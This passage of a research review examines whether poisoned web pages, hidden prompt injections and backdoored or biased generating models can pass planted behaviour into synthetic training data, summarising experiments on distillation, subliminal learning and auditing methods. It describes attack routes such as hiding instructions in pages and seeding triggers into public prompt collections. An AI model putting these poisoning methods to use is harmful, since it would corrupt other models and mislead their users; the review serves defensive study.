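Many of these instructions would never reach a rewriting model. In a wider collection that also drew on two other sources, about 70% of the instructions were in places a browser doesn't display, such as code comments and the technical headers that a server sends with a page. Text extraction normally removes these. But some operators hide instructions in the page itself by matching the text colour to the background, and an extraction program that ignores colour would keep them.

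Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise web pages that contained one of 100 instructions. When the models received the page as plain text, they followed the instruction 3.9% of the time, and the small models did so 8.0% of the time. When they received the page's HTML code, the overall rate was 1.1%, probably because the code showed that the text was hidden, although some models also failed because the code was too long for them. Rewriting pipelines use plain text, and developers often choose small models to save money, which suggests that the higher rates are more relevant to these pipelines.

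The tests used summarising tasks, and a model might behave differently when rewriting. If asked to paraphrase a passage, it could paraphrase an instruction in the passage rather than follow it, which would leave an odd sentence in the corpus but do little else. Rewriting each passage separately would also limit the damage to that passage.

The instructions now on the web are unlikely to plant a backdoor because they have many different aims. If all 9,676 pages reached a small model and it followed the instructions on 8% of them, about 770 documents would be affected. But more than half of the instructions in the wider collection ask for useless output, such as random numbers, and others are meant to stop companies from copying the page. About 1,000 promote a product or other content. An attacker who wrote instructions specifically for rewriting models might do better, though Khodayari and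 colleagues did not test this. They cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025.

Developers could look for cases where the model obeyed instructions in a page by comparing each rewrite with its original. Maini and colleagues made a similar comparison for another reason, using a language model to convert about 1,000 pairs of texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They found that the rewrites stayed close to the originals. Such a check would catch a passage that a model had replaced with random numbers or an unrelated story, but it would miss a faithfully rewritten false claim because the meaning hasn't changed.

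## Does a poisoned model write poisoned training data?

A poisoned model rarely writes its poison into training data when the prompts are unrelated to the planted behaviour. In the main experiment on this question, at most 1.10% of the generated items contained planted content, and usually far fewer did. But a small share of a large dataset can amount to thousands of items. The protection can also fail when the prompts match the poison or when an attacker designs the poison to spread.

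### An experiment with clean prompts

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on sets of 4,000 or 5,000 examples, of which 2% (80 or 100) were poisoned. They then had the poisoned models answer clean prompts and trained student models on the answers. The prompts came from a different part of the same public collections as the fine-tuning examples.

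The researchers measured the attack success rate by asking each poisoned model about the planted subject or giving it the trigger. They then measured the infection rate, which is the share of generated training items that contain the planted content.

They planted three claims: that Donald Trump is a bad person, that the mathematical constant e is 3.14 (it is about 2.718), and that OpenAI is the best technology company. Their main text describes the first aim as praise for Trump, but the planted sentences they list are hostile to him. They added each claim either as standalone text or as an answer to a question. They also used five published backdoor methods to plant each of three behaviours:

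| Planted behaviour | Form of the poison | Attack success rate | Infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value of e | Standalone text | 84.21% | 1.10% |
| Wrong value of e | Questions and answers | 100% | 0.22% |
| Favouring OpenAI | Standalone text | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| Favouring OpenAI | Questions and answers | 5.26% | 0.06% |
| Complying with harmful requests | Five backdoors | 84.85% to 89.90% | 0.00% to 0.12% |
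| Giving negative answers | Five backdoors | 24.50% to 100% | 0.00% to 0.45% |
| Refusing requests | Five backdoors | 54.00% to 100% | 0.00% to 0.40% |

For the claim about Trump, the infection rate was 0.00% with standalone text and 0.20% with questions and answers. All these rates are below the 2% of the models' own training data that was poisoned. Liang and colleagues write that the infection rate stayed below 0.1%, but 9 of the 21 values in their results are higher.

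The two models poisoned to favour OpenAI don't provide evidence of protection, because they hardly favoured the company even when asked. Most of the other models did show the planted behaviour when tested, so their low infection rates are more informative. The backdoor results include no clean model for comparison, so some of the items counted as infected may be ordinary refusals or negative remarks.

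To see whether the behaviour lasted, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the previous one's output for five generations. With ordinary poison, the attack success rate fell considerably after the first generation.

This experiment differs from one in which a false comment reaches a pretraining corpus. The poison entered during fine-tuning, not from web pages. The researchers used only one size of model, repeated only some of the experiments, and used the synthetic text for fine-tuning, not pretraining. A preference planted in pretraining might appear even less often in generated text, because post-training can weaken it before the model generates anything. But pretraining on synthetic text would expose a student model to far more of it than fine-tuning on a few thousand items does.

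### Why the planted content seldom appears

Liang and colleagues attribute the low rates mainly to the rarity of relevant prompts. Such prompts made up 0.09% or 0.24% of a general collection (depending on the planted subject), 0.23% of a collection used to train models to be harmless, and 0.00% of one focused on reasoning. More poison doesn't make these prompts more common, so if this explanation is right, even poisoning 40% of the generating model's training data would not help an attacker much.

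The explanation fits most of the results, but probably not all. When the wrong value of e was planted as standalone text, the infection rate was 1.10%, more than four times the largest share of relevant prompts in any of the comparisons. Some of the infected answers therefore probably came from prompts that didn't mention e. A problem about compound interest, for example, could require the constant without naming it. The model may also have learned to state the false value in unrelated contexts, because the standalone text didn't tie it to any question. When the same claim was planted as answers to questions, the model gave the wrong value more reliably when asked, but the infection rate was only 0.22%.

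### A small share of a large dataset

What matters to an attacker may be how many poisoned items the student sees, not their share of the dataset. Liang and colleagues report only the share, but the expected number is easy to calculate:

poisoned items = Q × q × a

Q is the number of prompts, q is the share of them about the planted subject, and a is the chance that the generating model gives the planted answer to a relevant prompt. With one million prompts, a relevant share of 0.24% and a 90% chance of the planted answer, the expected number of items with the planted answer is 1,000,000 × 0.0024 × 0.9 = 2,160.

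This example is hypothetical, but its infection rate of 0.216% is close to the 0.20% and 0.22% that Liang and colleagues measured when they planted claims about Trump and e as answers to questions. The example also produces many more poisoned items than the 250 documents that Graf and colleagues use as a rough threshold, though that threshold may not apply to planted claims. If 250 items were enough, about 116,000 prompts would produce them at this rate.

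An infection rate of 0.00% doesn't rule out a large number of infected items either. The backdoor rates all correspond to whole numbers of items out of 4,000, which suggests the researchers generated about that many for each test. Finding no infected items among 4,000 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.075%, or 750 items per million.

The calculation is most worrying for famous subjects such as Trump. People rarely ask about an obscure product and almost never type a secret trigger, so even a million ordinary prompts might produce no poisoned items for either. However, the rest of the corpus probably contains a lot of unpoisoned text about famous subjects, which helps protect them.

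If developers generate questions systematically, prompts about a poisoned topic might no longer be rare enough to protect the model. Suppose a developer wants to teach a model about cars and has a generating model compare every pair of 50 brands, with the same number of questions for each pair. Each brand then appears in 2/50, or 4%, of the questions, about 17 times the highest share in the collections of ordinary prompts. If the generating model favours Citroen in 90% of its comparisons, 10,000 questions would produce about 360 answers that favour it. This is an extrapolation from Liang and colleagues' explanation, since they didn't test such a pipeline.

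Some published datasets already cover a wide range of subjects. In one of them, Nvidia's set of 4.3 million science questions, a model answered the questions from what it already knew. If that model had learned a false scientific claim, it could have repeated the claim whenever a document led to a relevant question.

### Do students acquire the backdoor?

Later experiments tested the students directly instead of searching the generated text for poison. They used distillation, which trains a student to imitate another model, usually a larger one. Some students trained only on the generating model's text. Others also learned to match that model's probabilities for each possible next token, which reveal more about the model than its text does.

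In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six models with known backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. They distilled each into a clean student model with 7 billion parameters, using a public collection of ordinary instructions. On 300 harmful requests containing the trigger, every student complied less than 6% of the time, even though it had learned from the backdoored model's output probabilities. The trigger words appeared in about 1% of the instructions or in none, which supports the explanation from Liang and colleagues.

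However, five of the six original backdoors were fairly weak, with success rates between 10.3% and 36.7%, so there was little to pass on to the student models. The sixth is stronger evidence because its success rate fell from 93.3% in the generating model to 2.0% in the student.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested stronger backdoors, with generating models that refused 98.5% to 100% of requests containing the trigger. They had these models answer 3,000 ordinary prompts, then trained student models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the answers. On average, the students refused 1.31% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 2.19% before training, so the answers had passed on essentially none of the backdoor.

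When student models learned from the probabilities for the same prompts, they refused an average of 31.03% of requests containing the trigger, and one student refused 85.5%. The probabilities can reveal a slight tendency to refuse even when the model writes a normal answer. A developer who trains only on another company's published synthetic text may therefore be safer from this kind of backdoor than one who distils from the model's probabilities.

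It isn't clear why learning from probabilities passed on the backdoor in this experiment but not in the six tests by De Muri and colleagues, possibly because chat models already refuse some requests, so a student needs less training to refuse than to comply with a harmful request. The models and triggers also differed, and most of the results from Mansurov and colleagues come from a single training run.

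In their experiment, a search for the exact planted refusal found it in none of the students' answers, even though a model acting as judge found that one student refused 85.5% of the time. The students had learned to refuse in different words. Liang and colleagues formally define infection as the presence of the planted text word for word. If they also counted it that way in practice, their infection rates could miss paraphrases. Either way, the rates don't measure traits that pass to a student through text that doesn't show them.

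*Inherited or Learned?*, by Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), tested a refusal backdoor in three model families and checked whether students responded to the trigger itself or to any strange string. They calculated

S = A − C

where A is the refusal rate with the real trigger and C is the average refusal rate with six other strings of the same length. When none of the 3,000 prompts used for distillation contained the trigger, S was within 0.004 of zero in every family. These students had not learned the backdoor even though they also had access to the generating models' probabilities.

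### Prompts that match the poison

The result changed when Sumit and colleagues put the trigger at the end of some of the 3,000 prompts. The smallest student, which had 0.5 billion parameters, still didn't learn the backdoor when 60 prompts had the trigger, but when 150 did, it refused 95% of requests that ended in the trigger. A student of the same size trained only on the generating model's text refused 62% of them, so a student didn't need that model's probabilities to learn the backdoor.

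The researchers always used a total of 3,000 prompts, so the threshold between 60 and 150 triggered prompts may depend on either their number or their share. They note that if the number matters more, the same number of triggered prompts could have a similar effect in a much larger dataset, even if they made up only a tiny fraction of it.

An attacker might get a trigger into the prompts by typing it into a chatbot whose conversations go into a public collection such as LMSYS or WildChat. The attack would probably achieve little unless the trigger appeared in enough of the prompts and the developer used a generating model with the matching backdoor.

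A planted bias can pass to a student without a trigger if it concerns a task that the student's developer asks the generating model to do. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) planted biases such as recommendations for an invented shop in summaries of product reviews. They poisoned only 25 examples, or 0.25% of the generating model's fine-tuning data. When the attack targeted a single task, the generating model gave biased answers 69.4% of the time and the student 76.9%.

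In a broader version of the attack, the student showed the bias at least 5.7 times as often as the generating model did on tasks that were not part of the distillation. Distillation can therefore strengthen a planted bias as well as weaken it.

Chaudhari and colleagues assume that the attacker can see a sample of the prompts the student's developer is likely to use and can add examples to the generating model's fine-tuning data, perhaps through a dishonest contractor. Someone who can only post comments on web pages can do neither. But many developers use well-known public collections of prompts, so it may not be hard to guess which subjects the prompts cover.

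An attacker can also prepare for distillation. De Muri and colleagues showed that a trigger designed to survive distillation could reach a success rate of about 60% in student models that learned from probabilities. They warn that the failure of ordinary backdoors could give developers a "false sense of security". Liang and colleagues report that poison designed to spread through synthetic text reached infection rates as high as 88% and affected student models about as strongly as it affected the poisoned source model.

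Rewriting and seed text also weaken the assumption that an attacker can't influence the prompts, because part of each prompt is a web page. If a generating model has a backdoor that responds to a certain phrase, an attacker could post that phrase on web pages. The trigger would then reach the model in its prompt if a developer had it rewrite those pages. None of these experiments tested this attack. Whether it worked would depend on whether the phrase survives curation and whether the backdoor still works when the model is rewriting a page.

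## Can a generating model pass on a trait that its text does not show?

A generating model can pass on a trait that its text doesn't show, most reliably when the model trained on that text starts from the same parameters. Researchers have shown this with number sequences, stories, computer code and faithful paraphrases. But in each case they gave the generating model its trait directly, through instructions or fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that a preference learned from poisoned web pages spreads this way.

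### A preference for owls, passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described and named the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025). They used a system prompt, a standing instruction that a chatbot receives before the user's first message, to tell a generating model that it loved owls. They had it write sequences of numbers, removed any output that referred to the trait, and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student was a copy of the same model and never received the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did, according to a summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

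Fine-tuning on numbers might change a model's answers by itself, so the control students were trained on numbers that the same model generated without the instruction. Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers across the generating model's answers, which kept every number but destroyed the order. This sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, according to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. In that model, the preference seems to have depended more on how the numbers were arranged than on which numbers appeared.

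Cloud and colleagues found that a model could also pass on preferences through computer code. A model they had fine-tuned to misbehave passed on its misbehaviour through written-out mathematical reasoning and through numbers, even after they removed numbers with negative associations. But the effect almost disappeared when they trained Qwen, a model from Alibaba, on output from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Why a shared starting point matters

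Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student starts from the same parameters as the generating model, one sufficiently small training step on the generating model's output moves the student towards that model. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* that this result doesn't depend on what the output is about.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the generating model acquired its trait through a small change Δ_T to its parameters. On any set of prompts, this changes its outputs by roughly JΔ_T, where J is a matrix of how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the generating model's, its own parameters change by

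Δ_S = c JᵀJ Δ_T

where c is a positive number that depends on the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives

Δ_T · Δ_S = c ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A positive product means that the two changes point in broadly the same direction. The product can't be negative, whatever the prompts are about, and it is zero only if the trait has no effect on the outputs for those prompts. This guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different parameters, because it then has a different J, and most of the difference between the two models' outputs has nothing to do with the trait.

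The theorem covers the direction of one small step. It doesn't predict how far a student will move over a whole training run, or whether its answers will noticeably change. It also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, which used a system prompt, because a system prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its parameters.

### What carries the trait?

Zur, Ying and colleagues proposed in *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning* (2025) that when a model makes one token more likely, it also makes some unrelated tokens more likely. A model told to love owls might therefore write "087" more often, and a student model trained on "087" might become more likely to write "owl".

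Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that the effect persisted when they trained only on tokens without such links. They traced it to a small number of divergence tokens, where generating models with different preferences would write different tokens. The effect disappeared when they excluded these tokens from training.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for how those tokens change the student. A system prompt about owls shifts the generating model's internal activity in a nearly constant direction, called a steering vector, and fine-tuning on that model's output teaches the student a similar shift. When they cancelled the shift in the generating model while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. This would also explain why the effect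 is weak between unrelated models, since each model represents a concept like "owl" by a different direction.

The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers from a model told to love wolves. At the best setting, the student's answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but only 12.9% of the time when it used none, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The researchers used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, as developers do in pretraining.

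Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all the parameters, in a model with only 160 million of them. They also tested which features the two models need to share. The table shows results for students trained on numbers. A run counts as clear transfer if the student preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control student did:

| Relationship between the two models | Runs with clear transfer | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
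|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models is therefore possible, but usually much weaker. Even these small increases may overstate the risk, because the largest ones in the Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

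Tang and colleagues also built artificial sequences that copied how often each number appeared but not the order. These sequences retained 40% to 92% of the effect in the small Pythia models and 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo models. The order of the numbers may therefore matter less in some models than the shuffling test suggested.

### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues tested the case closest to rewriting web pages. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects, such as microscopes and software updates. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on 10,000 of the paraphrases.

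A second model scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for how well it kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded everything that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed any paraphrase with a word related to the animal, such as "ocean", "swimming" or "sonar" for dolphins.

In a further test, the sentences disparaged the animal, calling dolphins vicious bullies, for example. The table shows how many percentage points more often the student named the animal than a control student trained on paraphrases from a model with no stated preference:

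| Animal | Sentences about other subjects | Sentences disparaging the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

A student trained on thousands of insults about dolphins came to favour dolphins about as strongly as one trained on text about microscopes. But control students trained on similar insults showed no drop in their preference for the animal either, so the insults had little influence on their own. The result therefore doesn't rule out that hostile text could counteract a hidden preference. Gisler and colleagues suggest that text in which a model expresses its own opinions might have more effect.

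Biased paraphrasing is unlikely to explain the results. Another model rechecked samples that had passed the filter and rejected only 1.1% to 2.1% of them. The researchers found nine rejected paraphrases that softened or reversed an insult, seven about dolphins and two about eagles. In one, a suggestion to move money away from dolphins became a suggestion to spend more on them. No human checked the paraphrases systematically, so subtler differences may remain.

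The experiment covered one small model and five animals, only two of which produced a large effect. It also differs from the way developers use rewritten pages. They often have a finished model rewrite web text and then pretrain a new model on it, so the two models don't start from the same parameters. The experiment is closer to using a model to write its own fine-tuning data.

### From animals to social bias

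*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless-looking text could pass on a chosen stereotype. The researchers weakened the safety training of a generating model, instructed it to assume the stereotype, and had it produce stories, code and solutions to mathematics problems. They filtered out every item that mentioned the stereotyped group, even indirectly, and fine-tuned ordinary models on what was left.

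They measured bias with questions that don't contain enough information for an answer, such as who is likely to have committed a crime when the text gives no clue. The correct answer is always "unknown". The score is

bias = β × (1 − accuracy) × 100

where β measures how strongly the model's answers lean towards the stereotype and accuracy is the share of questions that it correctly answers with "unknown".

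Stories raised the score by an average of 25.2 points in Llama, 19.5 in Mistral and 16.4 in OLMo 2. Code raised it by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points, respectively. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's strength, because they come from whichever stage of training showed the largest effect. Mathematics had no meaningful effect, probably because a correct solution leaves little freedom in how to write it.

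The effect depended heavily on the generating model's trait. At a fixed stage of training, stories from the misaligned generating model raised the Llama model's average score by 21.6 points, while stories from an ordinary one lowered it by 3.4. Stories from a misaligned model without the instruction about the stereotype raised it by only 4.7 points.

The effect was also stronger within a model family. Data from a misaligned version of the same model raised the average score by 19.3 points in Mistral and 13.5 in OLMo 2. Data from Llama raised it by 6.6 points in Mistral and lowered it by 2.7 in OLMo 2.

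Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a hidden preference could pass between model families even after data filtering and paraphrasing. The strength of the effect depended on the poison's share of the data, so adding clean text should help more than it does against an ordinary backdoor.

### The missing link to poisoned web pages

For web poisoning to spread in this way, planted text would have to reach a training corpus and give the generating model a preference, and enough of that preference would have to survive post-training to affect text about other subjects. The experiments on subliminal learning start with a model that already has a preference. A model told that it loves dolphins and thinks about them all the time probably has a much stronger preference than web poison would produce. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, fine-tuning removed most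 of the preference that poison had planted in the larger models.

Tang and colleagues came closest to testing whether a trait learned from poisoned web content can pass to a student model. In some experiments, they fine-tuned the generating model on synthetic documents that presented a certain animal as the one people love most, so the model learned the preference from prose, much as it might from planted web pages. When the generator and student were different models, the preference for bears passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs.

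But the whole fine-tuning corpus was written to convey the preference, while poison on the web would be scattered among billions of ordinary pages. The effect on the student shrank steadily as the researchers removed the preference from a larger share of the documents. The students also learned from the generating model's probabilities for each next token, which are not available to a student trained only on published text. The effect fell sharply when the researchers left out the probabilities for animal names.

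Subliminal learning needs a shared starting point, which also limits what it could add to web poisoning. If both models descend from the same poisoned pretrained model, the student has already learned from the planted pages, so the generated text could at most strengthen a preference the student already has. If the developer pretrains the student from scratch, the student may have no such preference, but transfer from the generating model is likely to be weak. Subliminal learning would help an attacker most in the narrower case where the generating model was poisoned after the two models separated, for example through further training on newer web pages.

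Within these limits, the paraphrasing results suggest that if a rewriting model acquired a strong preference from the web, it could pass it on even while rewriting pages that contain no poison. Neither cleaning the pages nor checking that each rewrite keeps the meaning would then be enough to prevent this. The results for stories and code suggest that the same could happen when a model generates text without a source page. Mathematics problems with fixed solutions may be safer, although Cloud and colleagues did pass on misbehaviour through mathematical reasoning.

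Cho and colleagues also found that familiar stereotypes transferred much more easily than their opposites. In one test, stories from a model that had been told poor people are lazy increased the share of biased answers by 61.6 percentage points, while stories from a model that had been told they are diligent increased the corresponding share by only 4.6 points. This is likely because fine-tuning strengthens associations that a model already learned in pretraining. If so, a planted claim about an unknown product would be harder to pass on this way than a prejudice already common on the web, but nobody has tested this with planted claims.

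### Choosing and checking the generating model

Gisler and colleagues suggest that developers record which model wrote each piece of synthetic data, but they didn't test how much this would help. Such a record would let a developer find and remove a model's output if someone later found a problem with that model, though it can't prevent a trait from spreading. Such records could matter for a model such as Motif 3, whose developers relied heavily on Nvidia's public releases.

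A record of the generating model's name also does not show what the model learned. To trace a trait back to the web, developers would need to know the model's training data, which companies usually keep private. The record should also include the system prompt. In the paraphrasing experiment, the preference came entirely from the prompt, so an audit of GPT-4.1 nano without that prompt would have found nothing unusual.

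Auditing the generating model before use is more direct. A trait that does not show in the model's paraphrases about microscopes may be obvious when someone asks it for its favourite animal. When Tang and colleagues passed preferences on through numbers, the strength of the generating model's preference was a good predictor of the strength of the student's.

The prediction was less reliable when the generating model had learned from documents and the student learned from that model's probabilities. When the documents stated the preference at the beginning instead of the end, the generating model was about as biased, but substantially less of the preference reached the student. First-person statements strengthened the generating model's preference but reduced its transfer to the student. Two generating models could therefore get the same score in an audit even though one would pass on much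 more of its preference.

An audit also has to cover the right subject. A developer can test for common social biases, but can't ask the model about every product, politician and historical fact. A backdoor is even harder to find if the developer doesn't know its trigger.

Using a generating model from another family should reduce the risk, and developers who pretrain on another company's synthetic text already do this. Cloud and colleagues found almost no transfer from GPT-4o to Qwen, and the bias experiment showed less transfer across families. But Draganov and colleagues' results show that a different family isn't a reliable defence. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between models is possible when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects, as they do in most general training data.

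Tang and colleagues found that swapping the generating model and the student could greatly change the result. In 13 of their 30 pairs of different models, the student picked up more of the preference from the other model than from a generating model built from the student's own base model. This test used probabilities, and in 5 of the 13 pairs the more influential generating model had the weaker preference. Developers therefore can't assume that a less similar generating model is always safer. Using a generating model from a different family also doesn't protect against false claims that the generated text states openly.

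### Auditing the data and the student

Looking at a dataset as a whole can reveal a trait that no single item shows. Cho and colleagues calculated how much more likely each answer becomes when a model first receives a statement of the suspected bias:

w = log P(answer | prompt, bias statement) − log P(answer | prompt)

The method averaged w over the dataset for the biased statement and for each of 20 neutral statements of the same form. It flagged the dataset if the biased statement's average was more than three standard deviations above the mean of the neutral averages. It flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets with a religious bias but only one of six with a gender bias.

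To use this method, a developer has to know which bias to look for and have a suitable model to score the data. Cho and colleagues had each model score its own output, because a model from another family produced false alarms. This makes the method less useful for a dataset of unknown origin, and is another reason to record which model generated the data.

Egan and colleagues try to find a trait without knowing what it is. They fine-tune copies of one base model on several datasets from the same generating model and record how the parameters change each time. The changes needed for a particular task should vary from one dataset to another, while a hidden trait should leave a similar change in all of them. They estimate the direction of the trait as

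u ∝ S⁻¹ m

where m is the average change and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot. The researchers can then exaggerate the estimated direction and watch for changes in the model's answers. In tests with animal preferences, the altered model began to mention the animal in unrelated conversations, and removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the tasks.

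The method needs several varied datasets from one generating model. It returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to judge what the direction represents. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes another method, which identifies a trait from the parameter changes made by LoRA and doesn't need access to the training data. Neither method transfers easily to pretraining, where the parameters change enormously and there is no earlier version of the model to compare with.

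The simplest audit is to question the finished student, but this can miss a trait that changed during transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often acquire a trait similar to the generating model's. Nief and colleagues noticed the same problem when students trained to prefer wolves often named the wolverine. An auditor who searches only for the expected word would miss such answers.

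In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a judge model flagged 100% of direct-questioning evaluations of student models with a simple hidden preference as suspicious. It also flagged 30% of evaluations of a clean model, so an auditor would need a clean version for comparison. Direct questioning was much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated tool that runs longer test conversations, barely distinguished the poisoned students from the clean one.

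*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar divide. Its detector scored above 0.99 for traits tied to particular words, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper offers no comparable test for hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, and recommends provenance records and governance instead.
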